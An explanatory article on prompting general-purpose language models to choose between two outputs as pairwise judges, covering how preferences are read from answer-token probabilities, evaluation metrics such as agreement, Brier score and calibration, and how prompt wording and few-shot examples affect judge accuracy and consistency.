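# Prompting a general-purpose language model to choose between two outputs, and reading its preference from token probabilities

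## What a pairwise judge does and how its answers are measured

A pairwise judge is a large language model that is asked which of two texts is better. Developers use such judges in place of human raters to compare AI systems and to produce preference data for training new ones. The model needs no special training. A prompt describes the task, presents the two texts (the candidates) and asks for a choice. Researchers extract that choice from the model in three ways, which do not always give the same result.

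A pairwise judge comparing two summaries of a Reddit post gets the post, the summaries numbered 1 and 2, and an instruction to output the number of the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example, drawn at random from its data, of what its human raters had to compare. A vet assistant writing on the forum r/Pets has tried nearly every flea treatment on sale. Only the drug Comfortis has worked, but the poster worries about its side effects and asks what other owners use. In one summary, the poster says that fleas are growing resistant to most products, including Comfortis, and asks for something lasting that won't harm the dogs. In the other, the poster says that nothing has worked and that Comfortis is not a long-term solution. Both summaries misstate how well Comfortis worked, and a careful reader could prefer either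 one.

### Three ways to take the answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate writing, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

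Suppose that after the flea prompt the model gives "1" a probability of 0.39 and "2" a probability of 0.11, with the other half spread over openings such as "Summary" or "Both". Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are about −0.94 and −2.21. A calculation called the softmax converts them back to 0.39 and 0.11, then divides each by their sum, 0.50. The result is the preference distribution [0.78, 0.22], which puts 78% on the first summary.

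A researcher can instead take the choice from the text the model writes, without looking at any probabilities. The text might be a bare "1" or a paragraph that ends in a decision. A program then has to recognise the decision, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that models phrase the same choice in different ways.

The remaining option is to keep only the winner, as the one-hot label [1, 0]. Such a label can come from a written verdict or from rounding a preference distribution, so it is more a way of recording a preference than a separate way of asking for one. Rounding turns both [0.78, 0.22] and [0.51, 0.49] into [1, 0]. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the three options and chose the distribution because it is easy to compute and carries more information than a one-hot label.

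Lee and colleagues also give the usual definition of an "off-the-shelf" model, which is one trained for general use and not fine-tuned (trained further) for a specific task. That excludes reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score the preferred text higher. It also excludes fine-tuned judges such as JudgeLM, a version of the open model Vicuna fine-tuned on judgments from OpenAI's GPT-4. An off-the-shelf model may still have learned from human preferences, because most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model built on human comparisons guides the training. Lee and colleagues used judges from Google's PaLM 2 family that had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning.

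### Why compare pairs, and what for

A judge could also score each text by itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. Separate scores can miss a subtle difference between two good answers, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. The drawback of comparisons is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

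The advantage of pairwise comparison also depends on the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate on one benchmark when it compared two outputs directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, 79.3% against 74.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that seeing both texts together helps only a model strong enough to use the context.

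One of the two main uses of pairwise judging is to rank systems. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes it as a default tool for ranking chatbot responses, scoring model variants and filtering generated text, and gives cost as the reason. To turn the comparisons into a ranking, researchers often fit a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each item a strength and predicts each comparison from the difference in strength. However, in *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found inconsistencies in judges' comparison probabilities large enough to limit rankings built directly on them.

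The other main use is labelling training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge replaces the human rater in labelling pairs of outputs. A reward model learns from these labels and is then used to train another language model. Lee and colleagues put the cost at about $0.06 per labelled pair of summaries, with each pair judged in both orders at GPT-4's 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a human label. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to a baseline's 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

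### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of collections in which humans have already said which candidate they prefer.

- Reddit TL;DR holds posts with short summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues added more than 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries.
- Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues are conversations with an AI assistant, each with two possible replies, one of which a human marked as more helpful or as safer.
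- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, from creative writing to mathematics, with about 3,000 votes on chatbots' answers from 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply; it gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.
- *RewardBench* (2024) is a set of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response; its makers built it to test reward models.

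JudgeBench also appears in recent work. Its labels mark which answer is objectively correct, so it tests knowledge and reasoning more than taste.

### The measures

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the candidate that humans preferred. When the judge gives a preference distribution, its pick is the candidate with the higher probability. Random guessing gives 50% agreement, or about 33% when ties are a third option. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For example, 80% agreement with a 50% chance level gives a kappa of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

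Whether a judge is measured by agreement or kappa can change how good it looks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general-purpose judges and reported 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.51 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance explains only part of it, since 84.9% agreement at a 50% chance level would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the rest is probably because they leave human ties out of the agreement figure but seem to keep them in kappa.

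Consistency is the share of pairs on which the same candidate wins after the two swap places in the prompt. If 82 of 100 pairs keep their winner, consistency is 82% and the flip rate is 18%. Position bias is the judge's net preference for one slot, and it is measured separately. A judge that flips on 20 of 100 pairs, picking the first slot in both orders on ten and the second slot in both orders on the other ten, has a flip rate of 20% but no net preference. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a judge that always picked the longer text would never flip, even when the shorter text was better.

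The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the judge gives the first flea summary a probability of 0.78, it scores 0.05 when the human chose that summary and 0.61 when the human chose the other. A written verdict counts as a probability of 1, so a judge that gives only verdicts and is right on 78 of 100 pairs scores 0.22. If the same judge gave each of its choices a probability of 0.78, it would score 0.17 with the same number of correct answers. Agreement is the same whether the judge gave its choice 51% or 99%, but Wang and colleagues note that the expected Brier score is best when the judge states exactly the right confidence.

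Expected calibration error compares a judge's confidence with its accuracy. The researcher groups choices of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a judge is 90% confident in each of 100 choices and gets 80 right, and is 60% confident in each of another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05. A judge can have a low error and still be useless, as it would if it answered 50% to every pair. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a group, so *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) requires calibration inside many overlapping subsets of pairs at once.

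AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence puts cases in the right order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct choice has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct choices have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6. The correct choice has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies judges that answer yes or no about a single output, treats the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability. Written verdicts do badly on AUROC because they have only two possible values, so most cases tie and most of the ordering is lost.

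### How often humans agree

Every measure that relies on human labels inherits the disagreements among the labelers. On one subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time, and their hired raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Later work quotes these figures as "73–77%" human agreement on this data. Agreement between the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, so some of the disagreement came from missed details rather than differences in taste.

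Lee and colleagues compared their best judge's 78% on summaries with that range and concluded that it performs well in absolute terms. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and humans would probably agree with each other more often on those than on the full set.

On MT-Bench, two humans agreed on 81% of first-turn votes when neither declared a tie, and on 63% when ties counted. GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of the non-tied votes. The 85% excludes every pair on which GPT-4 changed its pick when the two answers swapped positions, because Zheng and colleagues recorded those as ties.

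A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. Suppose each rater independently sides with the majority view on 90% of pairs. Two raters will then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always gives the majority view will match a single rater 90% of the time. Human agreement is therefore not a strict upper limit for a judge, but 100% is out of reach. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) corrected for this effect on three sets of software-engineering ratings by scoring each human against the rest of their panel, as one would score a judge. Overall, the best judges from the original studies then scored below the human baseline, and newer frontier models did not consistently improve on them. The ratings were on a scale, so the result may not apply to pairwise choices.

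The human labels also limit how much progress a test can show. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, from small open models to frontier models from early 2026, and all of them scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, which labels answers by correctness, the same judges scored between 64.5% and 96.4%.

### Where the three approaches part

On an easy pair, all three ways of taking the answer give the same winner. They differ when the order of the candidates matters, because two opposed probabilities can average to a slight preference, while two opposed verdicts produce a tie. They also differ when the judge reasons in writing first. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the written reasoning has then already settled the answer and the verdict token merely copies it, so the token's probability reveals little about how close the decision was.

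A model asked for an immediate answer may not start with one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three small Qwen3 models would have opened with something other than an answer token on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, comparing the probabilities of the two answer tokens mostly selected whichever candidate came first. Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not release log-probabilities at all, so the written verdict is the only option for their models. For training, the disagreement is over whether to pass the 0.78 on to the next model with a soft label or discard it with a one-hot label. The better choice depends on whether that number reflects the quality of the two summaries or a quirk of the judge.

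## What goes into the prompt, and whether examples help

A judge's preference depends on the wording around the two candidates as well as on the candidates themselves. Lee and colleagues divide that wording into four parts. For the two flea summaries, their prompt would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preamble | The judge's role ("You are an expert summary rater") and the instruction to output 1 or 2 |
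| Few-shot examples (optional) | Another Reddit post, its two summaries and the line "Preferred Summary=1" |
| Sample to annotate | The flea post, headed "Text", and the candidates, headed "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" |
| Ending | "Preferred Summary=" |

A few-shot example is a comparison with the answer already filled in. A zero-shot prompt has none, a one-shot prompt has one, and so on. After the last example, a line tells the judge to follow the examples and the instructions.

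Ending the prompt with "Preferred Summary=" makes the answer token easy to find, because the obvious continuation is a digit rather than an opening such as "Both". Chat models need a different method, because they begin a new reply instead of continuing the user's text. With small open models, Wang and colleagues write the start of the reply themselves, such as "Rating A:" for a score, and read the next token.

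The sample has to show the judge who wrote what. Zheng and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user asked two chatbots for a plan based on the second idea each had just listed. One chatbot did so correctly, but GPT-4, the judge, looked up the second idea in the other chatbot's list and ruled against the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that splitting the two turns across separate prompts caused the error. Their prompt for longer conversations shows each chatbot's whole conversation in one block.

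### A multiple-choice question and a request for a verdict

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harm, so they had a model decide which of two replies was less harmful. They posed the comparison as a multiple-choice question. The prompt contains the conversation, a principle that states the criterion, the replies marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is to avoid replies that are too preachy, and a third names toxicity, racism and sexism.

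Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They labelled 182,831 pairs this way, about 11,400 per principle, so the labels did not depend on a single phrasing. They had the impression that this made the resulting reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. Their prompt regularly included few-shot examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle. For most of this work, the judge was a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and examples are the simplest way to show such a model what to do.

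The MT-Bench prompt of Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to be impartial, to consider six factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and not to favour a candidate for its position, length or name. The judge is asked to write a short explanation, then its verdict as A, B or, for a tie, C inside double square brackets, so that a program can easily find it.

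The warnings probably have little effect. Zheng and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, without the warnings or the request for an explanation, on 80 pairs of similar answers. GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two pairs, and Claude-v1's fell by one pair. GPT-3.5's fell by six pairs, from 46.2% to 38.8%, but removing the explanation may have contributed as much as removing the warnings.

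### A bare question or detailed criteria

Lee and colleagues compared a "Base" preamble, which is essentially the question of which candidate is better, with a "Detailed" one that resembles the instructions human raters get. For summaries, the detailed preamble defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. These definitions would matter for the flea pair. Both summaries misstate how well Comfortis worked, so accuracy counts against both. But the definition of coverage includes matching the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice, and this favours the first summary because it keeps the poster's request for a lasting and safe treatment.

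With no examples in the prompt and no reasoning before the answer, the detailed preamble raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%. Agreement went from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and only the gain on summaries looks like more than chance, though only slightly. Lee and colleagues suggest that instructions help more with summaries because judging them is a more complex task.

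Later results on criteria are mixed. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with a separate rubric (a structured list of criteria) for each kind of task. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the rubric raised accuracy on safety pairs from 84.2% to 95.3% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 95.1% to 93.2%. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the best judges do better with no task instructions or rubrics. It notes that most judging tasks reward standards that a model has already learned in training.

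These findings are compatible if criteria help only when they supply standards the judge would not apply by default. The safety rubrics of Jayarao and colleagues did this by specifying what a correct refusal contains and penalising both hedging and the refusal of harmless requests. Without such a rubric, a model could easily score a half-refusal differently from a particular benchmark, whereas most models can already recognise a good chat reply reasonably well.

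A prompt can also include a reference answer, which the judge compares with the candidates. This helps most when the judge might not work out the right answer itself. In a small test on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference. Jayarao and colleagues used references written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 77.1% to 85.7%, but their smallest judge's accuracy on chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%, possibly because a model with only 0.6 billion parameters can't use the extra text.

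### Labels, ties and the number of options

Lee and colleagues label the candidates with digits, and Bai and colleagues use letters. Either works if each label is a single token and the judge has no preference between the labels. Claude-v1 did have a preference. With the default MT-Bench prompt, it favoured the first candidate on 75.0% of the 80 similar pairs. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, that figure dropped to 11.2%, and they concluded that the model was partly favouring the name "Assistant A". Letters also have a small drawback when a researcher reads probabilities, because "A" is an English word and can begin a sentence unrelated to the verdict. Elaborate labels can cause formatting errors. Wang and colleagues found that small open models often left out the brackets that the verdict format required, so they dropped the brackets for those models.

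A tie option is more useful when the researcher takes a written verdict than when they read token probabilities. Probabilities can show a near-tie without a separate option, because a judge that rates the two summaries equally can put about 0.5 on each. A judge that must write "1" or "2" has to overstate a slight preference. However, a tie option also lets the judge avoid difficult decisions, and Zheng and colleagues asked even their human raters to use the tie button sparingly.

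Wang and colleagues tested scales with two, three and five options. On the two-option scale, the judge can only choose the better candidate. The three-option scale adds a tie, and the five-option scale also separates "slightly better" from "significantly better". Wang and colleagues averaged the options, weighting each by its probability, and combined both orders of the candidates. The table gives the results for judges that answered without reasoning first. The error is the mean squared error, which equals the Brier score when every label is 0 or 1.

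| Judge | Options | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 90.5% | 85.9% | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 89.5% | 85.8% | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 68.6% | 76.5% | 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 66.3% | 70.8% | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 58.5% | 64.8% | 0.153 |

Giving the model two options worked best overall. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the five-option scale by 10 points on RewardBench and almost 12 on MT-Bench. With GPT-4o, accuracy differed by at most one point, and the five-option scale had the lowest error on MT-Bench.

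The choice of test pairs partly explains this. Wang and colleagues measured MT-Bench accuracy only on the 1,132 pairs where the human raters unanimously chose a winner, which excludes the pairs a middle option is meant for. They measured error on all 1,814 pairs, counting a human tie as 0.5 and averaging split votes, and on that measure a finer scale reduced a strong judge's error. The benchmark AlpacaEval uses two options, while Arena-Hard-Auto and WB-Reward use five. Two options are safer for a small judge or for picking winners. A strong judge can use five when the degree of preference matters.

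### Which way the question points

In their harmlessness prompt, Lee and colleagues ask the model to choose the more harmful response. In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks how to embezzle money. The first response deflects the question, the second explains common methods, and the line below them reads "Preferred Response=2".

When the prompt asks which response is more harmful, the judge's probabilities must be swapped before they are used to train a reward model for harmlessness. If the judge gives the second response a 0.8 probability of being more harmful, the training label is [0.8, 0.2], which favors the first response. A developer who forgot to swap the probabilities would train the next model to be harmful. A check against human labels would reveal the mistake, since a judge with 69% agreement would appear to have 31%.

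Bai and colleagues avoid the inversion by asking for the less harmful reply. Their earlier work also gave them reason to think that the question's direction affects people. They had asked human raters to pick the more harmful reply at each step of a conversation, and they suspect this helped make the resulting assistant evasive. Asking which reply is worse directs attention to different things than asking which is better, so swapping the label may not fully undo the change of question.

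A reworded instruction can also spoil a test of judges if nobody notices that it reverses what the answers mean. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measure whether judges keep their verdicts when the instruction is reworded. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review, and one of its faults was a reversal of this kind. A judge that understood both wordings correctly gave opposite answers, and the benchmark counted this as inconsistency.

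### Examples and agreement with humans

Lee and colleagues selected their examples by hand to cover a range of topics. They then measured PaLM 2's agreement with humans, here again without reasoning before the answer:

| Preamble | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
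| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

On summaries and helpfulness, one or two examples made no difference or did slight harm. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and none is a clear gain. Eight examples did much more harm, lowering the score on summaries by 7.6 points. Lee and colleagues checked that every prompt fitted into the model's context window, so cut-off text does not explain the drop.

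To test whether badly chosen examples were the cause, Lee and colleagues ran the one-shot summary prompt ten times with the base preamble, each time with a different random example. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as with no example, so an unlucky choice probably doesn't explain the one-shot result. The test doesn't show whether bad examples caused the eight-shot drop, because every run used a single example.

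Harmlessness is the exception, with a gain of 2.7 points from two examples. Lee and colleagues used that two-shot prompt to label their harmlessness training data. They suggest that the model may have already understood the other two tasks, making examples unhelpful or distracting. Examples would also clarify the harmlessness prompt, because its preamble asks for the most harmful response and its ending calls that response "preferred". The embezzlement example shows which of the two words the judge should follow, which is unclear without examples.

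The reversed label cannot be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues saw a similar benefit without one. They asked models whether the assistant in each of 254 conversations had behaved harmfully or ethically, and few-shot examples clearly improved the models' accuracy. A model's default standard may differ more from the raters' standard on harm than on other criteria.

### Examples and consistency

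Zheng and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict the PaLM 2 figures. They gave their judges three solved comparisons (one where A was better, one where B was better and one tie), then measured consistency on the same 80 pairs of similar answers.

| Judge | Examples | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
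| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% | 3.8% |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 62 of 80 pairs, up from 52. Zheng and colleagues still kept the zero-shot prompt as their default, because the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. They also warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy and that the examples might introduce new biases. GPT-3.5 did develop a new bias, going from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

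The warning about accuracy was justified, since the few-shot judge performed about as well as the zero-shot judge when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench. The two studies do not conflict. Examples made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent, but they didn't make GPT-4 or PaLM 2 noticeably better at predicting people's preferences among ordinary answers.

Some of the extra consistency may have come from ties. Both answers in each test pair came from GPT-3.5, so many pairs had no clear winner, and a judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent. One of the three examples showed the judge how to declare a tie. If the judge only learned to declare ties more often, it would be more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

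### Why examples can help or hurt

Examples show the judge what form the answer should take. After an example ending in "Preferred Summary=1", a model is likely to output a bare digit. This matters most for a model without instruction training, such as the one Bai and colleagues used. Chat models gain less. The three examples eliminated GPT-3.5's unusable outputs but slightly increased Claude-v1's.

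Examples can also convey a standard that is hard to put into words. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of judging methods, describes several projects that put human assessments into the prompt for this purpose. One of them, ALLURE, repeatedly adds cases in which the judge's verdict was far off. Such cases are more likely to improve the judge's verdicts than typical pairs, which mostly match what it would have decided anyway.

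One drawback of including examples is that they lengthen the prompt. In the summary data, a post and its two candidate summaries average 304 words. Eight such examples add more than 2,400 words, so the post and pair to be judged make up only a ninth of the material. Details from the other posts can distract the judge, and the definitions in the preamble end up thousands of words away from the question.

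The answers in the examples can also bias the judge. In Lee and colleagues' one-shot summary prompt, the example's answer is "1", so the only example is a win for the first position. A model that continues patterns may then give "1" a higher probability regardless of what the candidates contain. Judging each pair in both orders cancels some of this bias. Balancing the answers across examples is an obvious precaution, but it doesn't always remove position bias. GPT-3.5's bias moved to the second position after three balanced examples.

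Finally, examples pass on the preferences of whoever labelled them. GPT-4 wrote the example verdicts in Zheng and colleagues' few-shot prompt, so GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were imitating GPT-4, including any biases it had, rather than human raters.

### Examples with newer models

Jayarao and colleagues gave their Qwen3 judges three, five or seven examples with correct answers and presented every RewardBench pair in both orders. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model when it answered without reasoning first. Compute is given relative to the prompt without examples and averaged over the four categories.

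| Examples | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| 3 | 92.0% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 3.7× |
| 5 | 93.3% | 68.9% | 91.4% | 79.7% | 5.8× |
| 7 | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2× |

Examples again helped on safety, as they had on harmlessness with PaLM 2, and again did not help on ordinary chat. The cost was also high again. Unlike PaLM 2, which collapsed with eight examples, this model did no worse with seven than with five. Another difference is that examples helped by 9 points on hard chat, where the answer with the better style is often the worse one. The correct answers in the examples may have taught the judge to put substance before style, which would be another case of examples correcting a default.

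Averaged over the four categories, seven examples added 4.5 points, rubrics added 4.9 for about 1.3 times the original compute, and reference answers added 6.2 for about 1.4 times, not counting the work of writing the references. For this model, rubrics helped as much as seven examples and used much less compute. Letting the model reason before it answered added more than any of these. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, examples still added 4.4 points on average, but rubrics added less than one and references lowered the score, perhaps because a very small model can copy a pattern more easily than it can apply a written rule. Even with seven examples, the smaller model was right on only 48.4% of the hard chat pairs, which is below chance.

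*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports that including examples of human judgments for each possible label barely improved the models' agreement with humans, and suggests that the prompts may have become too long for the models to follow. The main exception was Claude 3 Sonnet's rating of the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. The initial 4.5% suggests that the model was using the rating scale differently from the humans, which examples can correct. These tasks involved labels and ratings, so the results are only indirect evidence about pairwise judges, which don't use a rating scale.

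The newer results suggest that examples are worth trying when the judge's default standard differs from the one it should apply, but that they rarely help when the question is which of two ordinary answers is better. This evidence comes mainly from PaLM 2, GPT-4 and models with up to 4 billion parameters, and comparable tests of the frontier models of 2026 seem to be lacking. Those models can handle much longer prompts, so examples may distract them less, but they have probably already learned the common standards, so examples would also help less.

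### How much the wording matters

Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can produce different winners. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares a prompt that begins "You are an impartial judge" with one that asks the model to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and adds step-by-step instructions. Two judges each compared the answers to ten questions 20 times with each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the answer that won most of the trials changed with the prompt.

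That figure probably overstates the effect of wording alone. A judge that splits 11 to 9 on a close pair could easily split 9 to 11 when rerun with the same prompt. The step-by-step instructions also changed more than the wording. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be well above or below a quarter.

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed JudgeSense to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from random variation in a judge's verdicts. They tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items, and each judge saw each item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. They measured how often a judge agreed with itself on the same wording and how often it agreed across the two wordings. The difference between these rates is the effect of rewording. For example, if a judge repeats its verdict on 97% of items with the same prompt and on 94% with a reworded one, rewording lowers agreement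 by 3 percentage points.

The subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable, because a judge that often contradicts itself starts with low agreement that can't fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges that repeat their own verdicts on fewer than 90% of a task's items.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks tested, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for a practically meaningful effect. Within a model family, larger models were not reliably more stable. Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 had the largest loss, about three times the next largest. Choosing between two candidates was less sensitive to wording. This is a point in favour of pairwise judging, since a change of wording can alter how good a summary must be to get a 4 without changing which of two summaries the model prefers.

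A ranking that changes when one word of the prompt is replaced with a synonym is hard to trust, though a stable ranking can also be wrong. A researcher who tries only one prompt cannot detect this instability. Constitutional AI draws its principles at random, which offers some protection when the goal is a large set of labels, because the quirks of any one wording affect only about a sixteenth of them. A single verdict still depends on the principle drawn for it.

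## The case for reading the answer-token probabilities

To read a preference from probabilities, a researcher ends the prompt just before the answer token, runs the judge once, and looks up the probability of each of the two labels as the next token. The judge doesn't have to generate any text, and the researcher calculates the preference from the two probabilities.

### From two log-probabilities to a preference

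Suppose the flea prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", and the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.36 and "2" a log-probability of −1.61. The calculation has three steps:

1. Turn the log-probabilities back into probabilities: e^−0.36 = 0.698 and e^−1.61 = 0.200.
2. Add them: 0.698 + 0.200 = 0.898. The remaining 0.102 is on tokens other than the two labels.
3. Divide each by the sum: 0.698/0.898 = 0.777 and 0.200/0.898 = 0.223.

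These steps are the softmax, applied to the two labels alone. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities, the share of the first label is

p₁ = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e^ℓ₁ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. Here the difference is 1.25, which gives 0.777. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and each additional 0.69 doubles the odds in favour of the first label.

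Only the difference between the two answer tokens' log-probabilities matters, so a researcher can use the model's raw scores, called logits, instead. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Unfortunately, the total probability on the two labels cancels too. The judge in the first flea example gave the labels 0.39 and 0.11 and put the other half on other tokens, yet its preference distribution was also [0.78, 0.22]. You can't tell from the rescaled numbers whether the judge was about to answer or write something else, so the total is worth recording next to them.

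### From Constitutional AI to SCOPE

In 2022, Bai and colleagues normalised the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and used the results as training targets. They expected these probabilities to match real frequencies fairly well because the question was multiple-choice. Lee and colleagues did the same with the digits "1" and "2", and averaged the distributions from both orders of the candidates.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, used the method to judge generated text, including summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data. Their judges were open models with at most 13 billion parameters. They also described a substitute for researchers who can see only the judge's text output, which is to sample its answer several times and use the fraction of samples that choose each candidate.

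In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) take the logits of "A" and "B" at the first token of the reply and apply the softmax to those two alone. They used the MT-Bench prompt without its request for an explanation so that they could read the verdict directly. Bai and colleagues did the same calculation in 2022 and trained a model on the probabilities, whereas Badshah and colleagues use them to decide which of a judge's verdicts to accept.

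### When the judge would have opened with something else

The rescaled numbers are easiest to interpret when the two labels hold nearly all the probability, as they sometimes do. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had models continue a text with one of a few options, such as "red" or "blue", and found that instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on those options. Chat models often don't do this when they begin a new reply to a question.

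*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways that reading the first token can fail. The most probable first token may not be a label, because the reply would begin with something like "I believe the answer is A". Or it may look like a label but be an ordinary word, like the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

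The usual remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. The table shows the results on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. A first token is valid if the one the model finds most probable is a label. Accuracy is calculated by the usual method, which compares only the probabilities of the labels.

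| Model | Valid first token, plain | Valid first token, prefilled | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
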